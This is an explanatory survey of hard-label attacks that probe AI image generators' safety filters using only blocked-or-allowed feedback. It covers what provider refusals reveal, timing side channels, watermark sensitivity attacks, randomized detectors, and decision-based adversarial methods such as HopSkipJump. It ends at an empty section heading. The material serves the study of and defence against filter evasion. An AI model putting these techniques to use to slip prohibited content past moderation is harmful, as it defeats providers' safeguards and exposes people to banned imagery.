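# Hard-label attacks on image generators that reveal only whether an output was blocked

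## What an image generator's refusal reveals

An image generator is a model that makes a picture from a written description. Many people use one over the internet, with the model running on a provider's computers. Providers add safety filters meant to stop sexual, violent or otherwise prohibited pictures, and a user whose request is blocked typically gets a refusal instead of a picture. In a hard-label attack, the attacker looks for inputs the filter misses by sending many requests and noting only whether the service blocked each one. The name comes from machine learning, where a hard label is a classifier's decision without the score behind it.

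The problem is older than image generators. In the 1990s, researchers asked whether someone could remove a watermark from a picture using only a detector's yes-or-no answers. About twenty years later, others asked whether an attacker could use only an image classifier's decisions to find an adversarial input, one that the classifier misjudges although its content stays the same to a person. Researchers call such a search a decision-based attack. Defenders have responded by recording past queries, limiting query rates, banning accounts and drawing cut-offs at random. These defenses change either what an attacker learns from an answer or how many answers the attacker can collect.

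A query is one request to the system and the response it returns. A flagged query is one that the filter classifies as prohibited and blocks. The query budget is the number of queries, total or flagged, that an attacker can make before running out of money or time or being stopped by enforcement.

### From request to refusal

A user sends a prompt, sometimes with a picture to edit. If the prompt passes a prompt filter, the generator makes an image. A classifier called an output checker then inspects the image and decides whether the service delivers it or refuses. OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, states that the company filters all prompts and all generated images.

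Real image generators can have several filters. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) describes a pipeline with up to four, three that check text and one that checks the finished picture. The simplest text filter rejects any prompt that contains a listed word. Another converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how close it is to known sensitive content. In DALL·E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023, a language model rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it. The language model can refuse the request. It can also soften the prompt, in which case the user gets a milder picture than requested and sees no refusal.

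Leave the text filters aside for a moment. Write u for the user's input, z for the random seed that makes each picture come out differently, G for the generator, s for the score that the output checker gives a picture, and t for the threshold. The feedback is then

b = 1[s(G(u, z)) ≥ t]

where the bracket equals 1 (blocked) if the condition inside it holds and 0 (allowed) if it does not. With t at 0.8, pictures scoring 0.81 and 0.99 produce the same refusal, and pictures scoring 0.79 and 0.02 both reach the user. The cut-off is more than a convenience of notation: Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, which covers one of Google's image models, describes blocking responses whose confidence scores exceed a set level. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision changes from blocked to allowed.

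*Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker in roughly this position. The attacker has no access to the model's weights or the filters' thresholds, and does not know the number of filters, their types or the order in which they run. For each prompt, the attacker receives a single safe-or-unsafe signal, plus the image if the signal is "safe".

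Learning whether an output was blocked gives an attacker at most one bit of information per query, and usually less. If the attacker already expects a block with probability p, the average information is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. This equals one bit at p = 0.5 but only about 0.08 bits at p = 0.99, because the attacker could have guessed the result without querying. A long run of refusals therefore gives the attacker little information per query, which is one reason an attacker would rather work near the boundary than deep inside the blocked region.

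### What a search can do with one bit

Binary search can locate a filter's threshold on a line between two pictures, even if each answer reveals only whether a picture was blocked. Suppose the line has 1,000 steps, the filter blocks the first picture and allows the last, and the decision changes exactly once along the way. The search starts by testing the middle step. If the filter blocks it, the change lies in the second half, and if not, in the first. Each test splits the remaining possibilities evenly, so each answer gives a full bit of information, and ten answers are enough to find the threshold (2¹⁰ is 1,024). A line a thousand times finer would need only ten more.

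A binary search cannot recover from a wrong answer. If each answer had a 10% chance of being wrong, all ten answers in a ten-query search would be right only about 35% of the time, and an early error would send the rest of the search into the wrong half. Repeating each query can average out the errors, but it increases the total number of queries.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for research classifiers, has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 in total. Each value is a separate direction in which the picture could change. At 1,024 by 1,024, one of the sizes OpenAI recommends, there are more than 3.1 million. Binary search along one line through this space finds one point where the decision flips, but it doesn't show whether a far smaller change in some other direction would also have flipped it.

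Suppose an attacker wants to learn whether raising each of the picture's 150,528 numbers pushes the score up or down. If those facts are independent of one another, learning them all takes at least 150,528 yes-or-no queries. Trying random directions is also slow. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the one in which the score falls fastest is typically about 1/√d, or about 0.0026 here. A random step of length 1 therefore moves the picture only about 0.0026 along that direction, half the time the wrong way, and the rest of the movement is sideways.

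These figures describe how many queries a complete local map takes, but an attacker needs only one allowed picture with the prohibited content intact. A rough estimate of the right direction may be enough to find one. The number of dimensions therefore explains why the problem is hard, but only experiments can show how many queries a good attack needs.

The difficulty also depends heavily on what else the attacker can see. An attacker with full access to a model can compute its gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes as each input number changes. One backward calculation through the network gives all 150,528 entries. An attacker who sees only scores has to approximate the gradient by changing the input slightly and watching the score. Changing one number at a time takes one query per number plus one for the starting point, though cleverer schemes need fewer. Because the score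 responds even far from the threshold, the attacker can learn from a change that moves it from 0.97 to 0.96. With hard-label feedback, both versions return the same refusal, and the attacker learns next to nothing.

Some commercial products return scores. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a service that scores harmful content so that developers can apply their own rules. Villa and colleagues used it for measurement and got eleven scores for each text they submitted. A provider that sells scores in one product may not use the same scores, let alone the same threshold, in its image generator.

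An attacker can also prepare without querying the target by searching for an input on a substitute model, which the attacker controls and hopes is similar. The attacker has full access to the substitute and sends the target only the finished input, so the attack needs almost no queries. But the substitute's boundary may differ from the target's, and if the target refuses the finished input, the attacker learns almost nothing from that one bit about how far off the substitute was.

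### Where a generator differs from a classifier

The reasoning above assumes a classifier that accepts images directly, so that the attacker can change a pixel and ask again. A hosted generator takes away most of that control, because the user chooses words and G turns them into pixels in a way the user can't finely control. Changing one word may alter the whole picture. There is also no midpoint between two words, so binary search has no line to search along. Wen and colleagues get around this by mapping each prompt to a point in a continuous space, since distance, gradient and boundary have no direct meaning for sentences. This makes the geometry tractable in theory, but an attacker still has to submit a prompt, and most points in the continuous space need not correspond to one. Image editing is a partial exception, because the user supplies the pixels of the input, though still not those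 of the output.

The same request also gives different images. With u fixed, each new seed z produces a new picture with a new score, and a request near the threshold will sometimes pass and sometimes fail. What belongs to the request is its block probability,

p(u) = Pr[s(G(u, z)) ≥ t],

taken over the random seeds, and a single answer is one toss of a coin with that bias. Randomness can enter before any image exists, too. Villa and colleagues point out that the language model in DALL·E 3 behaves randomly when OpenAI sets it to vary its answers, so it may refuse a prompt once and accept the identical prompt the next time. Wen and colleagues include the seed in their description of the generator, but their filters' decisions depend on the prompt's position alone. Their boundary is therefore a sharp surface, where a real service would have a band in which the block probability climbs from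 near 0 to near 1.

When an image generator refuses a request, the attacker never sees the blocked picture, G(u, z). An attacker who uploads a picture to a classifier, by contrast, still has it after the classifier rejects it, and can study it, measure it or run it through a substitute classifier. The generator's refusal also looks the same whether the picture scored barely above the threshold or the checker mistakenly flagged something harmless. Some services have returned more than a refusal, though. Stability AI, in a support page from 2024 or earlier, described blurring some flagged images and preventing others altogether, and a blurred picture presumably reveals something about its composition.

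The answer "allowed" is also ambiguous. A request may pass because the checker missed prohibited content or because the picture contains none. Wen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the request passes and the picture keeps the meaning of the original request. The attacker has to look at each allowed image, or have another model do it, to know whether prohibited content got through. This check is much simpler in an attack on a classifier, because the attacker made the picture and can limit how far it strays from the original.

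A refusal may come from any of several filters. Wen and colleagues write h₁, …, h_K for the decisions of K filters, each equal to 1 for a rejection. The attacker observes only their maximum, which is 1 if any filter rejects. Suppose that a prompt filter refuses a request with probability a, and that an output checker blocks the picture with probability c if one is generated. The overall block probability is a + (1 − a)c. This is 0.6 when a = 0.2 and c = 0.5, but also when a = 0.6 and the checker never blocks anything, or when the prompt filter passes everything and c = 0.6. The attacker cannot distinguish these cases from block decisions alone, however many are collected. Wen and colleagues also argue that new wording that satisfies a text filter may lead to a picture that an image classifier is more likely to reject. The attacker would then see two refusals in a row and could not tell that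 the second came from a different filter.

### What providers put in a refusal

Developers who connect directly to an image service may learn more than the single bit that the one-bit model assumes. According to OpenAI's guide as of September 2026, the error message for a blocked image request may include the stage (input, output or, rarely, unknown) and one or more broad categories, such as harassment or violence. OpenAI withholds its internal classifier labels and scores. It also advises developers to show their own users a generic message in most applications, and to use the details for logs and support. A person using an app that follows this advice learns only that the request failed.

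Google's Imagen can reveal more than whether an output was blocked. Google publishes a table of 25 numeric codes in 14 categories, and most of the codes also show whether the prompt or the picture triggered the filter. A customer who asks for four pictures can also count how many come back. In one of Google's examples, two of the four are missing. The count has five possible values, from 0 to 4, so it can carry up to 2.3 bits. It also lets the customer estimate the block probability from a single request, though only from a small sample. Google's documentation is inconsistent about when the codes appear. *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists them as on by default, but according to the usage guidelines, a customer who sets nothing receives only the pictures that weren't blocked.

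Imagen can also return scores, rounded to one decimal place, if the customer asks for them. They cover the prompt and the pictures that pass. Google withholds them for pictures that its filter has blocked, so the score feedback is limited to the allowed side of the boundary. The scores may or may not be the s in the formula, because Google says that the scored attributes and the filters do not match one to one, that it does not filter on some attributes, such as health, and that it does not disclose the scores of some sensitive filters.

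Google distinguishes three kinds of refusal when a user asks one of its Gemini models for a picture. If the model itself declines, it usually replies with a sentence of text, and the response has the same status as an ordinary completed answer. If a filter blocks the prompt, the response includes a reason. If a filter blocks the finished picture, the response has a different status. Google's *GenerateContentResponse*, the reference for the response format, lists a blocklisted term as one possible reason for blocking a prompt, which would identify the mechanism as well as the stage. The format also has numeric fields for the probability and severity of harm, but Google does not state there that its image models fill them in for a blocked picture.

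Refusals from Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, reveal closer to one bit. According to the company's *Why is my prompt getting moderated?*, updated in June 2026, a refused request is marked "Request Moderated" if the system flagged the input before processing, or "Content Moderated" if it flagged the generated output. In the company's examples for developers, the result field is empty in both cases and no category appears. The formal specification, *Get Result*, allows an optional "details" object but does not define its contents. Counting delivery as a third outcome, a query reveals at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits.

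Other services report blocks in other formats. Runway's *Content Moderation System* describes a failed status with a failure message and code. When Bria handles requests in the background, it puts a zero-byte file in place of a blocked image.

A service that says whether the "input" or "output" filter blocked a request partly clears up the confusion between filters. In the example with a and c, it lets a developer estimate the two probabilities separately. The developer still can't see a blocked picture or its score, or control the pixels directly, and pictures still vary randomly. Services also have a legitimate reason to name the stage, because a customer whose harmless request fails needs some idea of what to change. The one-bit model best describes the position of someone using an app that shows only a generic error, and is a cautious assumption for everyone else.

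An attacker can time a refusal even when the error message is generic. Villa and colleagues showed that differences in response time revealed information about previously undocumented filters at several stages of DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3.

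## 1997–2007: yes-or-no watermark detectors and the first randomized thresholds

In the late 1990s, engineers were developing copy protection to be built into home recorders. The recorder would check a film or picture for a watermark, a pattern of changes too small to see, and use the result to determine whether to allow a copy. The detector returned only a hard label, "watermark found" or "no watermark found". Manufacturers would seal it in a tamperproof box so that nobody could read the pattern out of the hardware, but anyone who owned a recorder could feed it altered pictures and note the results without paying per query or being monitored.

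Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, described a yes-or-no watermark detector as an oracle that reveals up to one bit about the watermark in each experiment. US patent 6,415,040, by Linnartz, Maes and colleagues (2002), describes both an attack of this kind and a defence against it. The electronics company Philips first filed the patent in Europe in May 1997. Patent databases list it as *Device for optically scanning a record carrier*, which doesn't match its contents.

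### The sensitivity attack

The patent's example is a greyscale picture with N pixels. Write p(n) for the brightness of pixel n and w(n) for the watermark, which is +1 or −1 at each pixel. The marked picture is q(n) = p(n) + w(n), so no pixel moves by more than one grey level. The detector knows w and computes the correlation

y = Σ w(n) q(n),

summed over all N pixels. It returns "found" if y exceeds a threshold.

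For a marked picture, the sum y equals Σ w(n)p(n) + N, because w(n)² is always 1. A 512-by-512 picture has N = 262,144 pixels. If the watermark has equal numbers of pluses and minuses and is unrelated to the picture, and brightness varies by about 50 levels around its average, then Σ w(n)p(n) is typically around 25,600 (50 times √N), about a tenth of N. So y is near N for a marked picture and much closer to zero for an unmarked one, and a threshold around N/2 separates them easily.

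The attacker starts by damaging a marked picture until the detector stops finding the watermark, for example by lowering the contrast or turning more and more pixels neutral grey. The picture's quality doesn't matter at this stage. The picture must cross the detector's decision boundary at some point, since no reasonable detector finds a watermark in an evenly grey image.

Near the threshold, changing a single pixel can change the detector's answer. Raising pixel n by Δ changes y by w(n)Δ. Suppose the damaged picture's y is below the threshold by less than Δ. If w(n) is +1, the change pushes y over the threshold and the detector returns "found". If w(n) is −1, y falls further and the result stays "not found". One query therefore reveals the sign of one watermark value. The attacker then restores the pixel and tests the next one.

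Once the attacker has estimated all the signs, they multiply the estimated watermark by the smallest factor λ that makes the detector fail and subtract the result from the original marked picture. Subtracting λw lowers y by λN. If y starts near N and the threshold is N/2, λ need only be slightly above 0.5, and the attack alters the picture less than the watermark did. A random pattern of the same strength would typically move y by only λ√N, which is 512 times less in this example.

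The attack takes about N queries because there are N unknown signs and each query reveals at most one. At one query per second, 262,144 queries take three days. If the watermark has values other than ±1, the attacker has to run a short binary search for each component, which multiplies the number of queries by a constant. According to *On the fundamental tradeoff between watermark detection performance and robustness* (El Choubassi and Moulin, 2006), the number of queries is generally linear in signal size for a wide class of detectors, including ones more complicated than a simple correlation.

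An attacker can stop early but must then distort the picture more. Someone who knows the signs for only a fraction f of the pixels has to change each of those pixels by 0.5/f, which makes the mean squared change over the whole picture 0.25/f. Halving the number of queries therefore doubles the squared distortion.

### A random answer between two thresholds

Linnartz and colleagues attributed the weakness to the detector's sharp transition from "found" to "not found". Their detector has two thresholds, y₁ and a higher y₂. It always returns "found" above y₂ and "not found" below y₁, and it chooses between the two answers at random in between.

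The simplest version tosses a fair coin anywhere in the interval. Its upper end is easy to find, because an attacker who slowly damages a marked picture sees nothing but "found" until y drops below y₂, and then sees "not found" half the time. The first "not found" is a good sign that y has just crossed y₂. The inventors therefore preferred a probability that rises smoothly across the interval. In the linear version,

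Pr("found" | y) = (y − y₁) / (y₂ − y₁).

One way to build it is to draw a random number r between 0 and y₂ − y₁ for each query, add r to y and compare the total with y₂. This is equivalent to comparing y with a randomized threshold of y₂ − r. If changing one pixel moves y by 1% of the interval's width, the probability of "found" changes by one percentage point, so a single answer reveals almost nothing about w(n).

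The inventors reported that the best curve is, or closely resembles, a raised cosine:

Pr("found" | y) = ½ − ½ cos(π(y − y₁) / (y₂ − y₁)).

A quarter of the way up the interval, the raised cosine gives a probability of about 15%, where the linear curve gives 25%. Halfway up, both give 50%. The raised cosine is flat at both ends, so an attacker approaching from either side meets no sudden change. In the middle, though, it is about 1.6 times as steep as the linear curve, and an attacker learns more from a query there. The inventors gave no proof or measurements to support their preference.

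An attacker can get around the randomness by submitting the same picture many times. In the inventors' example, 100 submissions might return "found" 90 times and "not found" 10 times, which shows the attacker where on the curve the picture lies. To prevent this, the detector can compute its random number from the picture itself. It reduces the picture to a short number called a hash and uses that to seed a random number generator, which always produces the same output from the same seed. All 100 submissions then return the same answer, which had a 90% chance of being "found", and the attacker learns nothing from the last 99.

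This protects only against exact repeats. An attacker who changes the picture slightly between queries gets a new random number each time while y hardly changes, and can average over the results. The inventors' example of a hash, the sum of all pixel values modulo a fixed number, has another weakness. Raising one pixel and lowering another by the same amount leaves the seed unchanged, so an attacker who knew the hash could keep the threshold fixed. The inventors also proposed using y itself as the seed, which closes this gap because any change in y also changes the seed. They considered a detector that combined the smooth curve with both kinds of seeding particularly hard to attack.

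Philips's inventors claimed that their detector increased an attacker's work by several orders of magnitude, and Linnartz and van Dijk claimed a similar reduction in leaked information for their method. The interval also causes errors for honest users. If y₂ is set at the old threshold, the detector marks some unmarked pictures as marked that it used to pass. If y₁ is set there, the detector misses some marked pictures that it used to catch.

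### Secret subsets and an attack on randomized detectors

Venkatesan and Jakubowski's *Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking* (2005) randomizes the measurement instead of the cut-off. A spread-spectrum watermark spreads small pseudorandom values over many parts of a picture, in this case its frequency coefficients, which are numbers that describe how strongly each coarse or fine pattern of light and dark appears. The detector chooses many secret random subsets of these coefficients, computes a correlation on each, and uses the median.

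They tested this detector against a guessing attack. The attacker picks k coefficients, sets each to a large positive or negative value, sets the rest to zero, and submits all 2ᵏ sign combinations. When the signs match the watermark, an ordinary correlation detector responds strongly to an image that contains almost nothing. The attack worked against an overall correlation but, with k = 10, failed against the median. The median stayed near zero on all ten test images even when every guess was correct, while the average across subsets was high enough to confirm the guess.

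Each of the 500 subsets contained 1.25% of the watermarked coefficients, so a random subset includes at least one of ten chosen coefficients only about 12% of the time. Attacking ten coefficients therefore leaves about 88% of the correlations unchanged, and the median barely moves. With 32 coefficients, about 33% of the subsets are affected, and the share passes one half at around 55 coefficients. The experiments fit these figures well, since 32 correct guesses brought the median to the edge of a false detection and complete success took 64 to 128.

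Trying every combination of signs for 32 coefficients takes 2³², or about 4.3 billion, queries. Venkatesan and Jakubowski also suggested building a delay into the detector. A delay of 0.1 seconds per guess, for example, would stretch the search to more than 13 years. That estimate applies only to brute-force guessing, and they said the true security of spread-spectrum watermarks was uncertain. The attack they tested relied on a detector that returned the strength of its response, so a hard label would have given the attacker less information.

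In *Sensitivity Analysis Attacks Against Randomized Detectors*, El Choubassi and Moulin (2007) introduced a successful attack on randomized detectors and concluded that spread-spectrum schemes were still insecure.

### How much reliability a safer detector costs

El Choubassi and Moulin had proposed a randomized detector of their own in 2006 and found that it resisted probing better but detected watermarks less reliably. Their later paper, *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, treats this trade-off as a game in which the designer publishes a detector and the attacker chooses the best test signals against it. The designer tries to make the watermark as hard to estimate as possible while keeping detection errors below a set limit.

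The attacker in this game knows everything about the detector except the watermark. For each test signal, the attacker runs a binary search on the yes-or-no output to measure the detector's internal score, with some noise left over. If the search takes K steps and the attacker uses L test signals, the cost is KL queries. How much each measurement reveals about a watermark value W depends on how strongly the score reacts to W, and Fisher information puts a number on this:

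J = (1/σ²) E[(dφ/dW)²].

Here φ is the part of the score that depends on W, E is an average, and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. After many measurements, ρ per watermark value, the variance of the attacker's estimate can't fall below about 1/(ρJ), so the designer wants J to be small.

A second quantity, the error exponent β, describes reliability. For a signal with n components, the probability of a detection error is at most e^(−nβ), so the designer wants β to be large. The most reliable detector uses an accurate statistical model of the pictures, but detectors built on some slightly wrong models leak less information, so El Choubassi and Moulin let the designer use a wrong model on purpose. In their example, the true distribution of image coefficients has a shape parameter μ of 0.6, and the designer may build the detector for a higher value. Against such a detector, the attacker's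 best test signal sets the component under study to zero.

| μ used by the detector | Error exponent β | Fisher information J | Measurements needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (accurate model) | 0.00699 | 3183.1 | 1× |
| 0.68 | 0.00693 | 1204.2 | 2.6× |
| 0.80 | 0.00658 | 411.2 | 7.7× |

Reducing the error exponent by about 6% forces the attacker to take almost eight times as many measurements. For a signal with 1,000 components, the bound on the error probability rises from about 0.09% to 0.14%. With 10,000 components, it stays below 10⁻²⁸ either way, so the reduction matters very little for large images. However, the gain is a constant factor, and the number of measurements still grows in proportion to the size of the signal. These calculations assume idealized image data and a certain level of measurement noise. El Choubassi and Moulin did not run a real attack against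 the three detectors.

### The BOWS contests

The European research network ECRYPT put a watermark detector online in December 2005 and invited people to defeat it. Entrants in the contest, Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS), received three watermarked greyscale pictures of 512 by 512 pixels. They had to make the watermark undetectable in all three while keeping the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) above 30 decibels. A higher PSNR means a smaller change to the picture, and changing every pixel by 8 grey levels gives about 30 decibels. The organisers kept the watermarking method secret for three months, then published it and kept the detector running for three more.

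According to Westfeld's *Lessons from the BOWS Contest* (2006), the organisers at first allowed entrants 40 queries per day from each IP address. They raised the limit to 5,000 in January and lowered it to 3,000 by the end of March. Each query took two seconds or more.

The winners of the secret phase, Craver, Atakli and Yu, hardly needed the higher limits to work out how the detector operated. They submitted pictures so damaged that only a particular kind of detector would still find a watermark in them (*Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle*, 2007). One such picture, with a PSNR below 4 decibels, showed that the watermark lay in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. They then found that amplifying a few coefficients made the detector fail, and finished with an average PSNR of 39.22 decibels. In their experience, reverse-engineering guided by a person took dozens of queries, while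 an automated method took hundreds or thousands. Their own automated method averaged 1,016 queries to estimate a simulated detector's threshold, and the number grew roughly in proportion to the number of features the detector used. A limit of 40 queries a day would slow the automated method considerably, but a person who needs a few dozen queries could finish in a day or two.

By contrast, Westfeld ran the sensitivity attack on a large scale. His first attempt failed. He increased and decreased each of 4,096 coefficients by 20 and found that, for 308 of them, either change removed the watermark, which is impossible for a simple correlation detector with a fixed threshold. He suspected that the decoder inside the detector was scrambling the boundary, much as a deliberately randomized detector would.

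He got around the contradictions by starting with large changes to very few coefficients. In a picture of a strawberry, changing just three coefficients removed the watermark at 42.6 decibels. He then tested other coefficients one at a time alongside those three, and kept the ones that let him make all the changes smaller. After about 2,500 queries he had 30 useful coefficients and 49.0 decibels. After about 100,000 he had 424 coefficients and 60.7 decibels, with no pixel changed by more than two grey levels. Adding random noise until the watermark disappeared instead left the same picture below 20 decibels and visibly ruined.

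The watermark occupied 49,152 coefficients in each picture, so 100,000 queries is about two per coefficient, close to the linear estimate. That many queries take 33 days at 3,000 a day, but would take almost seven years at the original 40 a day. Westfeld won the second phase with an average of 58.07 decibels. His changes to the pictures had about 1/77 the squared error of the first-phase winners' changes.

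The contest doesn't isolate the effect of access to the detector, because the query limits changed partway through the first phase and the method was public in the second. Westfeld thought he could have reached the same quality without knowing the method. If he was right, the number of queries explains most of the improvement, and a tight limit would have let attackers remove the watermark crudely but not almost invisibly.

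A second contest ran from July 2007 to April 2008, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Break Our Watermarking System 2nd Ed*. Its watermarking scheme, *Broken Arrows*, had detection regions with deliberately designed and randomized shapes. Westfeld returned to the subject in *Fast Determination of Sensitivity in the Presence of Countermeasures in BOWS-2* (2009).

### Spam filters and the common problem

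Machine-learning researchers reached the same problem separately. In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied how an adversary could learn a classifier's boundary by querying it, with spam filters as a central example. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) summarizes Lowd and Meek's method for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. From a fixed starting point, the adversary changes one feature at a time and uses a line search to find the distance at which the decision flips.

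The adversary can compute the feature's weight from that distance, up to a constant. If the starting point is g below the threshold and the decision flips after feature i has changed by dᵢ, then wᵢdᵢ = g, so wᵢ = g/dᵢ. The adversary doesn't know g, but it is the same for every feature, so the distances determine all the weights up to one common factor, which is enough to describe the whole boundary. For a filter with 1,000 features and a ten-step search for each, the attack would take about 10,000 queries, again linear in the number of features.

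If a spam filter only checks whether particular words appear, a line search has no continuous path to follow, as with prompts to an image generator. The second step of the watermark attack still works, because an adversary with a message right at the boundary can add or remove one word and see whether the decision changes.

Quiring and colleagues argued that the two fields had been solving one problem without noticing. Both the person removing a watermark and the person evading a classifier look for the smallest change t that produces a different decision:

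minimize d(t) subject to f(x + t) = y*,

where d measures the size of the change, f is the detector or classifier, x is the original input and y* is the decision the attacker wants. In the same way, estimating a watermark corresponds to reconstructing a classifier's weights. Quiring and colleagues found that both fields had tried randomization and complicated boundaries as defences. Only watermarking researchers had tried stateful detection, which looks for an attack in the history of queries.

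Quiring and colleagues tested whether a defence from machine learning could protect watermark detectors. The sensitivity attack relies on pictures that no honest user would submit, such as the half-grey test image in the Philips patent, and Craver and colleagues had already suggested that detectors should refuse such extreme inputs. Quiring and colleagues gave the detector a model of what ordinary copies of a picture look like after compression, added noise or a change in brightness, and made it return random decisions for anything too far from them. They then attacked 50 small pictures with a successor of the sensitivity attack. When the model was strict enough, the watermark survived and the attacked pictures were of much lower quality. A looser model let the attack succeed, while a tighter one risked rejecting ordinary copies and gave the attacker a new boundary to exploit. The defender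 also has to build a model around each protected picture, which suits a watermark owner better than a service that receives pictures it has never seen.

The attacks need changes to work on neural networks. A correlation detector's boundary is flat, with the same w(n) everywhere, so an attacker can measure the effect of each pixel on a ruined grey picture and apply the results to the original. A neural network's boundary curves, so measurements made at one point hold only nearby, and the attacker has to keep repeating them while moving along the boundary.

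## 2017–2026: attacks that follow a classifier's decision boundary

In 2017, most attacks on image classifiers needed either the model's internal details or its confidence scores. An attacker with neither could build a substitute model, but this might require access to the original training data. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge showed in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that the decision alone was enough. Their method, the Boundary Attack, starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original image while keeping it on the wrong side of the decision boundary. They tried it on two commercial classifiers from Clarifai.

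Later attacks also try to find the closest picture to an original x that gets a different decision. Researchers measure closeness in two ways, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 distance of 10 is equivalent to changing every value by about 6.6 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 means no value changes by more than 8 levels.

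An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier makes any wrong decision, while a targeted attack has to cause a particular one. Most of the figures below come from untargeted attacks on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Project, turn and step

Most decision-based attacks follow a common plan, which Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) describe in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. The attacker starts with a direction θ from the image x towards an image in another class. Somewhere along that direction, the classifier's decision changes. In each round, the attacker finds that point, then chooses how to change θ and by how much, aiming for a direction in which the boundary is slightly closer to x.

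These attacks use two operations. A check takes one query and shows whether the classifier's decision has flipped at a given distance in a given direction. A distance measurement finds where the decision flips, usually by binary search, and takes about ten queries for a precision of one part in a thousand. The methods differ mainly in how they divide their queries between checks and measurements.

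The Boundary Attack uses only the classifier's decisions. The attacker starts with noise or a photograph from another class, takes a small random step that brings the picture closer to the original image x, and queries the classifier. If the classifier still gets the picture wrong, the attacker keeps the step; otherwise, the attacker undoes it and tries another. The attacker also queries random points nearby to help set the step size. Westfeld's attack on the BOWS watermark worked in a similar way.

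A failed step in the Boundary Attack's random walk gives the attacker some information about which way the decision boundary faces, but the attack discards the step without using that information to choose later ones.

In 2018, Minhao Cheng and colleagues proposed OPT, which turns the yes-or-no problem into one about distances. Let f be the classifier and y its decision on the original picture. They defined

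g(θ) = min { r > 0 : f(x + rθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y },

the distance from x to the boundary along θ. Each query still returns only a decision, but g is an ordinary number, and the attacker can look for the θ that makes it smallest. To find out which way to turn the arrow, the attacker adds random vectors r₁, …, rₙ to it, measures the distance along each new arrow, and computes

(1/n) Σ (g(θ) − g(θ + rᵢ)) rᵢ.

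This sum gives a positive weight to changes that bring the boundary closer and a negative weight to those that push it away. The attacker then turns the arrow in the resulting direction, doubling the size of the turn while the distance keeps falling. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the measurements needed for these steps accounted for 98% of OPT's queries. At ten queries per measurement, trying 20 random vectors takes 200 queries.

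Cheng and colleagues' next method, Sign-OPT (2019), replaces most of the distance measurements with single queries, testing each new arrow once at the current distance. If the decision has flipped there, the boundary is closer along the new arrow and rᵢ gets a weight of +1. Otherwise, it gets −1. The same 200 queries now cover 200 random vectors instead of 20, but the attacker no longer learns how much closer or further away the boundary is.

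### A gradient from yes-or-no answers

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) applied the same idea at a point on the boundary and explained mathematically why it works. Let S(x) be a hidden score that is positive where the attacker gets the decision they want, negative where they don't, and zero on the boundary. The attacker sees only its sign, φ(x), which is +1 or −1. The gradient ∇S is at right angles to the boundary, so its direction, called the normal, is the quickest way across.

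Suppose x is now a point on the boundary. The attacker picks a random direction u of length 1 and takes a tiny step δ along it. Since S(x) = 0,

S(x + δu) ≈ δ ∇S(x)·u,

so φ(x + δu) is +1 if u points to the attacker's side of the boundary and −1 if it points to the other. Multiplying u by φ leaves it alone in the first case and reverses it in the second. Either way, φu points to the attacker's side.

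Now split u into a part of size β along the normal v and a sideways part w. Then

φ(x + δu)u = |β|v + sign(β)w.

The first term always points along v. The second is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so it averages to zero over many random directions. The average of φ(x + δu)u is therefore E|β| times v, where E|β| is the average size of β. This average points exactly along the normal. Chen and colleagues proved that its direction also approaches the normal as δ shrinks to zero when the boundary is curved.

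With a limited number of queries, some of the sideways movement remains. In d dimensions, E|β| is about √(2/(πd)). The sideways parts of n random directions are almost unrelated to one another, so their average has a length of about 1/√n. Comparing the two lengths gives the cosine between the estimate and the true normal:

cosine ≈ √(2n/(πd + 2n)),

which is close to √(2n/(πd)) when n is far below d.

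HopSkipJump begins with n = 100 queries. For a picture with d = 150,528 values, the cosine between the estimated direction and the right one is then about 0.02, so they are almost 89 degrees apart. That cosine is still about eight times larger than a single random direction would give. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 would take nearly 79,000 queries at a single point.

By the same reasoning, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump lose little by ignoring distances. Exact measurements in n random directions would give a cosine of about √(n/d). Signs alone give about 80% of that (a factor of √(2/π)) with a tenth of the queries.

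An attack can succeed with a rough direction because it repeats the process many times and doesn't need to get every pixel right. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which an attack with access to scores succeeded more than 70% of the time after working out the gradient's sign for only the 20–30% of values where the gradient was largest.

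After estimating the normal, HopSkipJump takes a step along it. In round t, the step starts at the current distance to the original divided by √t, and the attacker halves it until the picture lands on the wanted side of the boundary. A binary search then moves the picture back towards the original until it reaches the boundary again. The number of random directions used to estimate the normal grows with √t, so later estimates are more accurate.

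The binary search has to be very precise because a random step of length δ moves the picture only about δ/388 along the normal. If the picture is much further than that from the boundary, nearly all 100 checks return the same answer and the attacker learns almost nothing. For the ℓ2 version, Chen and colleagues set the tolerance at d^(−3/2), or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ here, which takes 26 queries. When the answers are still uneven, say 70 of one and 30 of the other, the attacker subtracts their average before combining them, which reduces the noise. A larger δ would allow a less precise search, but because the boundary curves, the possible error in the estimated direction grows with δ². Chen and colleagues therefore made δ proportional to 1/d.

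### Searching in fewer dimensions

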